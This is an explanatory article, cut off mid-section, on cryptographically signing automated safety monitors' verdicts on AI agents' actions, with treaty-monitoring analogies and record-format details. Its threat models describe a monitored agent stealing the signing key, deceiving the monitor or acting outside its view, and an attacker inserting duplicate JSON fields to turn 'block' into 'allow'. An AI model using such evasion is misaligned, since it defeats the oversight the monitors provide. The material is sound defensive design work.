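# Digital signatures on automated safety monitoring verdicts

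## What a signed monitoring verdict is

A signed monitoring verdict is an automated monitor's digitally signed judgement of something an AI system read, wrote or proposed to do. The signature is a short value, computed from the judgement with a secret key, that lets other people check who signed the judgement and whether anyone has changed it since. Software publishers sign their updates in the same way so that a computer can refuse a tampered copy.

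Programs act on monitoring verdicts almost at once, and auditors or regulators may consult the stored copies long afterwards. None of them saw the monitor run, so without a signature they have to trust every machine and administrator that handled the record. Farley (2026) notes in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that whoever operates an ordinary central log can silently alter or omit an entry, and outsiders cannot check independently. A signature removes the need to trust the handlers not to have altered the record. Readers still have to trust the signer, and the signature does not show whether the monitor judged well.

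### One file, one verdict

A company's AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps, proposes to send a file to an address outside the company. The company's software first passes the proposal to a *monitor*, an automated system that judges an AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions against a safety policy. The monitor may be another language model, a smaller classifier or a list of rules. Here it returns a risk score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor blocks anything that scores at or above the company's threshold of 0.20, so its judgement on this proposal, the *verdict*, is "allow".

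Software around the monitor writes the verdict into a *verdict record*, along with the agent, file, destination, score, threshold and time. The *gate*, an ordinary program that makes no judgements, reads the record and allows the file to be sent. A year later, a business partner complains that the company leaked its data, and an *auditor* opens the record to find out what the monitor concluded. The record has been stored all that time in a database that the company's administrators can edit.

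### Hashing, signing and verifying

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. The same data always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives an entirely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The verdict record can therefore contain the digest of the outgoing file instead of its contents. An auditor who later obtains a copy of the file can hash it and compare the digests to check whether it is the file the monitor judged.

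Signing also needs a *key pair*, two linked values that one party generates together. The *signing key* stays secret, and the *public key* can be shared with anyone. A signing algorithm takes the record and the signing key and returns a signature. A verifying algorithm takes the record, the signature and the public key and returns "accept" or "reject". In a sound scheme, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a signature that the verifying algorithm would accept for a new record. Cryptographers call this property unforgeability.

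RSA is one of the oldest signature schemes. In a small example with the primes 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with the exponent 3, and the signing key is the exponent 7. The product of the exponents, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. This means that raising to the power 7 and raising to the power 3 undo each other when only remainders on division by 33 are kept.

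Suppose a verdict record has the digest 9. The signer raises 9 to the secret exponent, 7, to get 4,782,969, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 15, as the signature. A verifier hashes the record and gets 9, then cubes the signature to get 3,375. Dividing that by 33 also leaves 9, so the verifier accepts. If someone has altered the record so that its digest is now 4, the signature still yields 9 and the verifier rejects. A forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 4. With a modulus as small as 33, anyone can find that number, 16, by trial. Real RSA moduli are 2,048 bits or longer, which is over six hundred decimal digits, and at that size nobody knows a feasible way to forge a signature without the secret exponent. Real implementations also pad the digest to a larger size before signing, because the unpadded version has other weaknesses.

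A *message authentication code* (MAC) also detects alteration, but the parties use the same shared secret to create and check it, so an auditor who can check a MAC could also have created it. The choice between a MAC and a signature depends on whom the parties suspect.

### When someone changes "block" to "allow"

Suppose the agent proposes to send a different file, the monitor scores it 0.61, and the verdict is "block". Someone who wants the file out can change "block" to "allow" in the record as it travels over the network from the monitor to the gate. A gate that accepts unsigned records will then let the file through. If the gate verifies signatures before acting, it will hash the altered record, find that the signature does not match, and stop the file. The signature protects against this tampering only if the gate performs the check and the company has programmed it to stop the action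 when the check fails.

Someone can also alter a verdict later, in storage. Suppose an employee overrides the gate, sends the file by hand, and then edits the stored record to read "allow" so that the transfer looks authorised. A signature cannot prevent that edit, but verification will fail when an auditor checks the record a year later. The auditor can then change the word back to "block" and verify again. If the signature now passes, the auditor has recovered the original verdict, since only the holder of the signing key could have signed that text. This method works only when the edit is small enough to guess, and it doesn't show who made the edit.

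A signature on a single record does not stop the employee from tampering in other ways. They can delete the record, which leaves nothing to verify. They can replace the "block" with a genuine signed "allow" from another day, which passes the check; cryptographers call this a *replay*. If they have obtained the signing key, they can also sign a new record.

A valid signature also does not make the verdict correct. If the first file did contain the partner's data and the monitor missed it, the record with its score of 0.03 would still verify. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about decisions on running AI systems, does not treat a signature as proof that a report is true, because anyone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out. Abak also notes that evidence of a monitor's decision does not show that the instruction reached the gate, that delivery of the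 instruction does not show that anything happened, and that an observed effect does not show that the decision behind it was right. The signed "allow" therefore shows the auditor what the monitor returned for the first file, but the auditor needs other records to determine whether the file then left the company.

### Test-ban sensors

Engineers faced the same problem in nuclear arms control. States negotiating limits on underground tests wanted seismic sensors on one another's territory, where each sensor would sit unattended in the country it monitored. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* recounts that in the late 1970s, while such talks were under way, the US nuclear weapons laboratory deployed an unattended National Seismic Station in less than 18 months.

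The data from such a station had to convince people who did not trust each other. The host state might alter the data to hide an explosion, the state receiving the data might invent an explosion to accuse the host, and other governments would have to decide whom to believe. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on this problem for years. His *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* separates two aims of authentication, which are to establish who originated a message and to establish that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. Both aims apply unchanged to the file-sending agent, whose gate must check that the "allow" came from the monitor and is not left over from last week.

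Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumed both sides were deceitful and looked for a system that both could trust anyway. His solution joins two or more private authentication channels in a chain, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. No data has to be kept secret from anyone, which matters to a host worried that a foreign instrument might be sending home other information. All the parties would have to act together to produce an undetected forgery, and an outside arbiter could verify that the data were authentic. Simmons assumed that the measuring system existed and that cheating could occur only through manipulation of its data. His solution therefore does not cover an explosion masked from the seismometer, or a sensor swapped before the data reached the signing equipment.

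By the 1990s, the audience for monitoring data had grown from two suspicious governments to many. In 1996 another Sandia report, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring and its use at all critical stations. This suits the treaty, which entitles every state party to the raw data as well as the processed results. If all those states checked the data with the same secret key, any of them could forge it.

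The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose preparatory commission runs the monitoring network until the treaty enters into force, still works this way. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes a digital signature embedded in the data flow from each station, together with tamper-detection devices on the equipment enclosures. The devices cover some of what Simmons had set aside. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, about 90 percent of them running. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a course in April 2026 where station staff would learn to generate key pairs and to request and install certificates, the signed statements that tie a public key to its owner. A conference poster by Mukhortova compares MACs with signatures for readings from on-site inspections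 and credits only signatures with non-repudiation, meaning that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

Under Article IV of the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), the states that host the stations own and operate them, while the organisation pays to authenticate their data. A company that runs a monitor over its own AI agent is in much the same position as a host state, since it operates the instrument that might produce evidence against it.

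The AI case is harder in two ways, though. Several stations, sometimes of different kinds, may detect the same explosion, so a false reading at one can be checked against the others, whereas the 0.03 in the example comes from a single monitor and nothing else measured the same thing. Stations also send data continuously, so an interruption is easy to notice, but a monitor produces a verdict only when an agent happens to propose something, so a missing verdict leaves no obvious gap.

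### Signed verdicts in late 2026

AI monitoring does not yet have a comparable network or set of operating rules. The available formats are recent, experimental and written by individuals. Farley's is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It lapses on 2 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and under its opening notice it should be cited only as "work in progress". Farley works for ScopeBlind, a vendor, and some record types in the draft carry the vendor's own names. The format covers decisions about which tools an AI agent may use, particularly over the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. The possible outcomes are to allow a request, deny it, limit the rate of requests or require approval.

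An independent researcher created AIREP, and the first beta of its current version came out on 9 September 2026. Abak calls it experimental and "not a ratified standard". Outside implementers have built one program that produces AIREP records and another that checks them, but the two use different versions of the format, so nobody has yet shown that one outsider's records pass another's checker.

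Farley and Abak both use the signature scheme Ed25519, which is based on elliptic curves rather than, like RSA, on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Both also follow the same published rule for turning a record into bytes. But the running example's verdict would be "allow" in Farley's format and "release" in Abak's, and a gate built for one could not read the other. Farley's record of an access decision can carry a reason code and a digest of the policy, which suits a rule that either matches or does not. It has no field for a numerical risk score, so a monitor that returns 0.03 against a threshold of 0.20 would need one added.

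Older standards cover related tasks. According to Abak, OpenTelemetry standardises the vocabulary of system telemetry, AuthZEN standardises how one program asks another for an authorisation decision, and in-toto and SCITT standardise signed statements about software and its supply chain. Abak argues that none of them provides an individual record of what a monitor decided and what followed. Abak has a proposal to promote, but these distinctions seem plausible. A company that wants to sign its monitor's verdicts in late 2026 will probably adopt an experimental format or design its own.

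For the file-sending agent, the company first has to decide which threat the signatures should guard against, since an outside attacker, a careless administrator and the company itself call for different signers. It must then specify exactly which bytes the signature covers, choose a signature scheme, and protect the signing key for as long as an auditor may need to check the signatures. Signing must not delay the agent, and the gate must properly verify each verdict before acting on it. Someone must be able to detect verdicts that never reached the archive, and to establish that the monitor the company approved, not a weaker substitute, produced the 0.03. Finally, the company has to test the whole system and present its records in a form that an auditor can use without trusting any of its staff.

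## Deciding who might forge a verdict and who should sign it

A signature protects a verdict only against forgery by those who don't have the signing key. The company with the file-sending agent therefore needs to know how strong that protection is, and then decide who should not have the key.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers define the protection as a game between an attacker and an honest signer. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out the version now in general use. They complained that people had called schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack. The game has three steps:

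1. The signer generates a public key pk and a signing key sk, and gives the attacker pk.
2. The attacker sends the signer any messages it likes and gets back a valid signature on each. It can choose each message after studying the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker outputs a message m′ and a signature σ′. It wins if σ′ verifies on m′ and the signer did not sign m′ in step 2.

If Q is the set of messages the signer signed, the attacker A wins with probability

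Adv(A) = Pr[ Verify(pk, m′, σ′) = accept and m′ ∉ Q ],

which cryptographers call its *advantage*. The probability covers the random choices in generating the keys, in signing and in the attack itself. A scheme is *existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack* (EUF-CMA) if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

Goldwasser and colleagues defend letting the attacker pick the messages with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings. A monitor is in the same position because the agent writes the proposals, and the monitor's software signs a record that includes part of each one. If an outsider plants instructions in a document that the agent reads, the outsider chooses some of the signed text.

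The attacker's goal in the game is deliberately easy. Goldwasser and colleagues order the ways of breaking a scheme from the most to the least damaging:

- In a *total break*, the attacker works out the signing key.
- In a *universal forgery*, the attacker finds a procedure that signs any message as well as the real key would.
- In a *selective forgery*, the attacker signs one particular message chosen beforehand, such as an "allow" for the file that the monitor blocked.
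- In an *existential forgery*, the attacker signs at least one new message, which may be nonsense.

The small RSA key with modulus 33 and public exponent 3 shows the difference, if the signer applies the secret exponent, 7, to the message without hashing it first. A forger can pick any number as the signature, say 5, and cube it to get 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. So 5 is a valid signature on the message 26, but the forgery is only existential because the forger had no control over the 26.

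If the forger can also ask for signatures, it can sign a message of its choice. To sign 4, for example, it asks the signer to sign 2 and receives 29. It then multiplies 29 by itself to get 841, and dividing by the modulus leaves 16. This is the valid signature on 4, because in unpadded RSA the product of two signatures is the signature on the product of the messages. The method works even when the modulus is too large for trial and error. Hashing and padding prevent both tricks, because the forger would need a record whose padded digest equals the number it ended up with.

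The company should insist on EUF-CMA, because a scheme that rules out existential forgery, the easiest kind, also rules out the more damaging kinds. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that an existential forgery may be only a minor nuisance, and a gate that accepts only well-formed records would reject most nonsense. But the online text *Signatures* treats EUF-CMA as the minimum for deployment and the weaker guarantees as mostly of theoretical interest.

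Some implementations need *strong unforgeability*, a stricter definition in which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message the signer has already signed. Such a signature is usually harmless because the verdict is unchanged. But if a gate refuses to accept the same signature twice, an attacker who can turn one valid signature into another could use the same "allow" again.

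The game does not cover replay, because obtaining a genuine signature and resending it is not forgery as Goldwasser and colleagues define it. In the University of Massachusetts lecture notes *Digital Signatures*, replay is instead handled by counters or timestamps added on top of the scheme.

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. In a scheme with 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each performed a billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years. An attacker can also stop early with a smaller chance of success, so cryptographers often require that running time divided by success probability be at least 2¹²⁸. An attacker who can perform 2⁸⁰ operations then has a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 281 trillion. These figures hold only if nobody finds a better attack, and they do not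 account for stolen keys or faulty software.

### Five attackers on a monitoring system

Someone on the network between the monitor and the gate can change, delay or drop messages but holds no keys. The monitored agent writes the text that the monitor judges, and it may have tools that read files and run programs on the company's machines. If those tools can open the file that holds the signing key, the agent can steal the key. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything until verifiers stop accepting it. A log administrator can edit or delete stored records. The monitor's operator, here the company itself, can change the monitor, its threshold and its inputs, and will often hold its signing key.

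The table compares how each protection works against possible forgers. A *chain or log* links records by their digests, so changing an old record affects every record after it. An outside *witness* keeps copies of the chain or log's latest state. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about which program the computer is running.

| Attacker | Signature | MAC | Witnessed chain or log | Attestation | What none of these stops |
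|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network | Exposes altered or invented verdicts | Same | Can help to expose lost verdicts | Little | Cutting the connection |
| The monitored agent | Exposes forgeries, if it cannot reach the key | Same, if it cannot reach the secret | Exposes later edits | Little | Deceiving the monitor, or acting where no monitor is watching |
| A log administrator | Exposes edits | Exposes edits, unless the administrator has the secret | Exposes deletion or reordering of witnessed records | Little | Losing a record before the witness has covered it |
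| The monitor's operator | Nothing, if it holds the key | Nothing | Exposes changes made after witnessing | Can expose a substituted monitor | Feeding the monitor false inputs, or bypassing it |
| A key thief | Nothing | Nothing | Can expose backdated records | Little once the key is out, though secure hardware makes theft harder | Signing false new verdicts until verifiers reject the key |

Signatures are most useful against the network attacker and the administrator. They offer no protection against an operator who holds the key, and in the file-sending example the business partner suspects the operator.

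### When a MAC is enough

A MAC gives the same protection as a signature against anyone who lacks the secret. David Wagner's lecture notes define MAC security with the same kind of game, where a forger who collects tags on messages of her choice still cannot produce a valid tag on a new one. A MAC is enough if the company runs both the monitor and the gate, and the gate only needs to check that a verdict came from the monitor unaltered.

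A MAC is also enough when the only suspect is a language model that does not have the secret. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design by Abhinaba Basu in which the software that runs an agent attaches a MAC to each tool result. The software can then detect when the agent claims a result that the tool never returned. The design does not protect against a dishonest operator, who controls both the software and the secret.

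The partner's auditor needs a signature. The company could have made the tag after the complaint arrived, so a valid tag cannot convince her that the monitor ever returned 0.03. The tag would not help her in court either, since anyone able to check a MAC could have made it. A court can repeat her check of a signature using only the public key. Grenet's *Lecture 8. Digital signatures* lists public verification, transfer and non-repudiation as the advantages of signatures over MACs. Abak changed AIREP accordingly, from accepting a MAC at the middle of its three assurance levels in version 0.1 to requiring an Ed25519 signature in version 0.2.

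A signature shows the auditor only that someone with the signing key signed the record. If the company holds that key, it can still write and sign a new "allow" verdict after the complaint.

### Four places to put the signing key

The agent can hold the signing key. In the Agent Passport System, one of several rival designs Figuera surveys, the agent that carries out an action signs the receipt for it. The signature ties the agent's key to the action, but anyone who hijacks the agent can probably use the key too.

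*A proxy run by the operator* can sign on the agent's behalf. According to Figuera, Farley's reference program sits between the agent and its tools and signs decisions for whoever runs it. Pipelock, another product, runs a signing program beside the agent's software. Its developers rank signing inside the agent's process as the weakest option and list signing by an independent third party as future work. A proxy protects against forgery by the agent, but the operator can still sign whatever it likes.

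*A separate monitoring service* can judge the proposal and sign its own verdict. It is the only one of the four that produces the score itself. If an outside firm runs the service and keeps the key, the company cannot change a verdict or invent one. The company can still send the service a doctored proposal or none at all. It also has to show the firm files that may be confidential.

*The service that receives the agent's call*, such as the file-sharing site the agent sends the file to, can sign a receipt for what arrived. The service has no information about the verdict, but its operator has no obvious reason to protect the company.

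*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the party under audit cannot supply all the evidence itself. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent, and the agent's signed log contains two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and never logged it. The signatures verify in both cases. An auditor who has only the log must give the same answer in both cases, and a verdict that the claim holds or that it fails would be wrong in one of them. The only sound answer is that the records do not settle the matter. A log from a mail gateway outside the agent's control would distinguish the two cases because it would contain the third email.

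Zhao's model lets the audited party omit actions but not invent them. The proof still holds for a party that can do both, since that party has more ways to mislead. Zhao's treatment of who counts as independent is weaker. In Zhao's example, the firm's own IT department exports the gateway log. That may satisfy a manager who distrusts the team running the agent, but a business partner who suspects the whole firm would want a log from someone outside it.

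Few systems currently have a second writer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. A language model first read the code, and a model from another vendor reached the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the sixteenth. The researchers also kept their own ledger outside the agent's software, at the points where it called the model and acted on its environment. In one set of runs, they altered 66 records in one place each, and comparison with the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations without flagging any of 84 clean records. Because the researchers made the alterations themselves, the figures may not hold against a determined insider, but the method doesn't require judging whether a record looks honest.

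The company should probably have a separate monitoring service sign the verdicts. Its own staff can run the service if the aim is to catch a misbehaving agent or a careless administrator. To convince the partner, the company should have an outside firm hold the key and should also collect evidence from whoever received the file.

### Sello and the receiving service

Figuera's protocol, Sello, puts the signing key with the receiving service. It is designed for an *owner* whose agent runs on infrastructure that somebody else operates. The adversary may control the agent and everything the operator runs, including the network path and any logging system, and may submit anything it likes to a public log. Figuera assumes that it has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's decryption key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest. Sello has four defining properties:

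1. The service that receives a call signs the receipt with its own key, which neither the agent nor its operator holds.
2. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it.
3. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log, an append-only record that outsiders can check, and independent witnesses countersign the log's state.
4. The owner finds the receipts in the log without help from the agent or the operator.

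The service cannot rely on the agent to supply the owner's public key for encrypting receipts, because a hijacked agent could supply someone else's key and make the receipts unreadable to the owner. Sello therefore puts the owner's public key inside the authorisation token, the signed credential that the agent presents with each call. Changing the key would invalidate the token's signature.

Suppose the file-sending agent calls a file-sharing service that uses Sello. The service checks the token, accepts the file and writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt, signs the encrypted version together with a digest of the token, and sends the signed entry to the log. Later the owner computes the same digest from its copy of the token and asks the log for matching entries. The owner checks each entry's signature and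 proof of inclusion in the log, then decrypts the receipt.

The receipt would help the auditor determine whether the file reached the service, which the signed "allow" does not show. But the receipt contains neither the verdict nor the score of 0.03. When the monitor blocks a file, the service receives no call and has nothing to sign. Such receipts can therefore corroborate signed verdicts but cannot replace them.

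Sello also assumes the owner is the party who needs convincing, but in the example, the company is the owner and the partner suspects it. Only the company can decrypt the receipts, so the auditor would depend on it to disclose them. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well, but has not built this.

Figuera acknowledges several ways the protocol can fail. The most basic is *suppression*. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the owner cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. He suggests having chosen services send regular signals during a session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but the operator could block those too. A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. Other services' receipts may then fail to match, which Figuera offers as an extra safeguard, not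 a guarantee. Finally, a service can sign an old event again, so owners are supposed to treat receipts that match in every important field, including the time to the second, as one event.

Adoption may be the hardest problem. Services have to do extra work for somebody else's benefit, and Figuera puts adoption at zero. He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will pay only the services that issue them, or that customers will pay more for those services. He compares Sello with seven rivals and finds that only Sello has all four properties, but he chose the properties himself. Signet, which he considers the closest rival, already has tool servers sign their responses with their own keys.

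### AgentBound's two signatures

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) ask both the agent and the service that judges it to sign. Their framework, AgentBound, checks each proposed action against the agent's delegated permissions, a set of rules signed by its owner, and a description of the action provided by the site where it would take place, then applies the strictest judgement. In one of their examples, an agent proposes launching an advertising campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require review, so the outcome is "review" and a person has to approve the launch.

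The agent signs the resulting record, R, with its key sk_A. The AgentBound service then signs the record, the agent's signature and the final decision, d, with its own key, sk_S:

σ_A = Sign(sk_A, R)

σ_S = Sign(sk_S, R ‖ σ_A ‖ d)

The symbol ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. Since the second signature covers the first, nobody can later remove the agent's signature or attach it to another decision without the verifier detecting it. The service also cannot forge a proposal in the agent's name unless it has the agent's key.

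This resembles Simmons's chain of channels for treaty monitoring, except that his participants distrusted one another and each guarded its own channel. A company that runs both the agent and the AgentBound service holds both keys and can produce both signatures. Abak notes more generally that different keys do not prove different signers, because one actor can control several. AIREP requires a verifier to have separate grounds for accepting a witness as independent.

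The agent's signature also adds little if someone has hijacked the agent, since the hijacker can have it sign whatever the service will accept. An agent could also hold up the record of a denial by refusing to sign it, unless the service can issue the record alone. Kaul and colleagues assume that the owner's and the service's keys stay secret, that the enforcement engine is sound and that no action can bypass it. They have not yet published results from running the framework. For the auditor in the file-sending case, AgentBound would be useful if an agent's operator disputed what the agent proposed, but it would not protect against the operator.

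### The correctly signed false report

No choice of signer rules out the correctly signed false report that Abak warns of. Dai and colleagues produced something close to this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to its software's log, then made the software falsify the log as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A signature from the same software would also have verified, because the records were false before they were sealed.

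Adding signers makes a false verdict harder to sign, because more people have to lie, but it doesn't make one impossible. Neither does publishing the records in a transparency log. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* compares registration in such a log to notarisation. A notarised record can still be false, though its signer will find it harder to disown.

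An honest signer can also sign a misleading record if the record claims more than the signer observed. In Zhao's example, constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to a press address after its chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's account. The firm's policy requires approval from a separate authorisation server, which has none on file. A signed record stating that "a person approved this email" would be wrong even though the signing software had not been tampered with, because the software had detected only a click in a chat window.

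The monitoring service should therefore sign only that it received a file with a certain digest and scored it 0.03. The authorisation server should sign that a person approved the transfer, and the receiving service should sign that the file arrived.

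## Writing the record that gets signed

A signature covers only the bytes the signer gave as input. If the monitoring service signed only the word "allow", anyone could attach that signed verdict to any file. The record has to contain whatever the verdict depends on, and the signer and every verifier have to convert the record to exactly the same bytes.

### The fields

A full record for the file-sending example could look like this, with invented digests shortened for printing:

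```json
{
  "type": "example:monitor-verdict",
  "item_digest": "sha256:9c41...07be",
  "action_digest": "sha256:e2d8...5a13",
  "agent_id": "agent-12",
  "verdict": "allow",
  "score": 0.03,
  "threshold": 0.20,
  "monitor_version": "leak-monitor 2.4.1",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:71fa...c690",
  "session_id": "ses_41c7",
  "sequence": 1182,
  "nonce": "b7Qx...9eTk",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:03.218Z",
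  "issuer_id": "monitor-key-7"
}
```

The first digest is of the outgoing file, and the second is of the whole proposed action. The company writes the action out as a small record containing the tool, the file's digest and the destination address, and stores that record separately.

| Field | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|
| `type` | Pass off another kind of signed record as a verdict |
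| `item_digest` | Attach the "allow" to a different file |
| `action_digest` | Get approval for one destination, then send the file to another |
| `agent_id` | Use one agent's approval for another agent |
| `verdict` | Change "block" to "allow" |
| `score`, `threshold` | Loosen the threshold for one file and later claim that the usual one applied |
| `monitor_version` | Run an older, weaker monitor and later claim that it was the current one |
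| `policy_digest` | Rewrite the rules after a leak and claim that they had always been in force |
| `session_id` | Reuse the verdict in another session, or hide that two actions belong together |
| `sequence` | Delete or reorder records unnoticed |
| `nonce` (a random value used once) | Resend an old "allow" for an identical request |
| `issued_at` | Use last week's "allow" today |
| `issuer_id` | Present one monitor's verdict as another's |

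In several rows the suspect is the company itself, and those fields constrain the company only if someone else holds the signing key or already has a copy of the record.

The action digest matters because an agent could get an "allow" for the partner's address and then change the address before the file goes out. The gate can catch this by hashing the call it is about to make and comparing the result with `action_digest`. In AIREP, Abak puts the digest of the authorised action in one record and the digest of the executed action in another. This lets an auditor compare them afterwards too, although a match shows only that the two records agree.

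Farley's format has an optional field for a similar purpose. It holds a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions the action needs and a timestamp. Two policy engines can use it to show that they evaluated the same action. But the hash does not cover the file, and it covers the destination only if the permissions include it, so it would probably not reveal a changed address.

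If the record includes both the score and the threshold, an auditor can check that the verdict follows from them. Most existing formats have no field for either. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a receipt for decisions about whether a request may go to a language model. The receipt contains an outcome but no score, and verifiers must reject any receipt with an unlisted field. Farley's format lets implementers define new record types, which is how the example gets its own `type`. Like Chueayen's receipt, AIREP fixes its core fields, but it allows named extensions, one of which could hold a score.

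A policy's digest identifies its rules more reliably than its name, because the name can stay the same when the rules change. Chueayen's receipts list names such as "budget_guard". Farley's format includes an optional policy digest, which Gomes Marques (2026) makes compulsory in a stricter version intended for regulatory compliance.

The session identifier is useful because individually harmless actions can add up to a leak. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read customer records and may send email, but should not send email straight after reading the records. The verdict on the email looks unremarkable by itself, but an auditor who can find the other signed records from the session will see what the agent had just read. The session identifier also limits replay. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed token that records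 which person authorised an agent's task. The token is valid only in the session for which it was issued, and it expires after 24 hours by default.

The signer chooses the time in `issued_at`. As Chueayen points out, the signature shows that the signer signed that value, not that it signed at that time. Farley's receipts have a timestamp but no nonce or sequence number unless an implementer adds them. A gate needs both the nonce and the time to refuse stale verdicts.

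AIREP also requires each record to include a statement of what it covers and what it does not. The monitoring service could write there that it judged the file's contents but did not check whether a person had approved the transfer. That would make it harder for the company to claim later that the verdict covered more.

### One record, many byte strings

The example record is written in JSON, a text format for structured data. Most programs would read these two lines as the same data:

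```
{"score": 0.03, "threshold": 0.20}
{"threshold":0.2,"score":3e-2}
```

The bytes differ, so the digests and signatures differ too. If a database parses the record and later writes it out in the second style, verification fails although nobody has tampered with anything.

One remedy is a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing each record. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define the one that both Farley and Abak use, also known as RFC 8785. A program applies five rules:

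1. Leave out all whitespace between elements.
2. Write every number as JavaScript would, which turns 4.50 into 4.5 and 2e-3 into 0.002.
3. Write text as it is, escaping only control characters, quotation marks and backslashes.
4. Sort the field names in every object, including nested ones, but leave the order of lists alone.
5. Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

The canonical form of the example is one line that starts with `{"action_digest":` and ends with `"threshold":0.2,"type":"example:monitor-verdict","verdict":"allow"}`. The stored copy can keep its original layout, because the signer and the verifier each derive the canonical form when they need it.

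Numbers cause the most trouble. The scheme treats each one as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion (9 × 10¹⁵). A time in nanoseconds since 1970 is now about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and at that size the available values are 256 apart, so two verdicts a hundred nanoseconds apart could end up with the same time. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

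Small scores are also a problem, because JavaScript writes 0.00002 where Python writes 2e-05. Chueayen's own number rule avoids this by forbidding issuers to sign a value below 0.0001 that needs an exponent, so they have to round it first. Rounding would lose information if a monitor produces very small scores. It would be simpler to record scores as text, or as whole numbers of parts per million.

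**Text** can cause similar problems. Some programs replace "é" with the escape code `\u00e9` by default, and others leave it unchanged. Unicode also allows two ways of writing "é", as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The canonical scheme does not convert between them, so a program that changes a file name from one form to the other breaks the signature.

**Duplicate field names** can let an attacker past the gate. Suppose the monitor signs a record containing `"verdict":"block"`, and someone on the network inserts `"verdict":"allow"` in front of it. JSON parsers differ in which value they keep. If the signature checker keeps the last and the gate's parser keeps the first, the checker computes the original canonical form and accepts the signature, while the gate reads "allow" and sends the file. Rundgren and colleagues, Chueayen and Abak all forbid duplicates. Abak adds that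 the check has to run on the raw text, because an ordinary parser will already have discarded one of the values.

AIREP also rejects records that start with a byte-order mark, three invisible bytes that some programs add to the front of a text file. Some parsers skip the mark and others stop with an error, so two verifiers could reach different results on the same file.

### Signing the bytes as sent

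The other remedy is to sign the exact bytes the monitor sends and have the verifier check the signature before parsing the message. This removes the need for a canonical form. It also stops an attacker on the network from inserting a duplicate field, because any added byte invalidates the signature.

Three common formats work this way:

- JSON Web Signature (JWS) encodes the content in base64url, a plain alphabet that survives transmission unchanged, and signs the encoded text.
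- COSE does the same job for a compact binary format called CBOR. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, uses it to put a model's identity and the hashes of its input and output in one signed object.
- DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, signs the content together with a label for its type.

Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the exact input to a DSSE signature, which includes the length of each part. For a record containing only the verdict, it would be:

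```
DSSEv1 36 application/vnd.example.verdict+json 19 {"verdict":"allow"}
```

The type is 36 bytes long and the content is 19. These lengths fix where each part ends, so moving characters from one part to the other changes the signed bytes.

The drawback is that someone must keep the signed bytes unchanged. A company that splits its records into database columns cannot reliably rebuild those bytes, and base64url text is awkward to search or read in a log. Rundgren and colleagues canonicalise JSON so that a record remains ordinary JSON after signing. They say XML signatures often failed to validate because programs interpreted XML's complex canonicalisation rules differently, but they expect JSON's simpler structure to avoid this.

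For a new format, signing the transmitted bytes is probably safer than canonicalizing the record first, because two programs can canonicalize it differently. The company can store the original bytes next to a searchable copy. Farley's format and AIREP both require RFC 8785, so if the company adopts either, it should use a tested library for that standard.

### Domain separation

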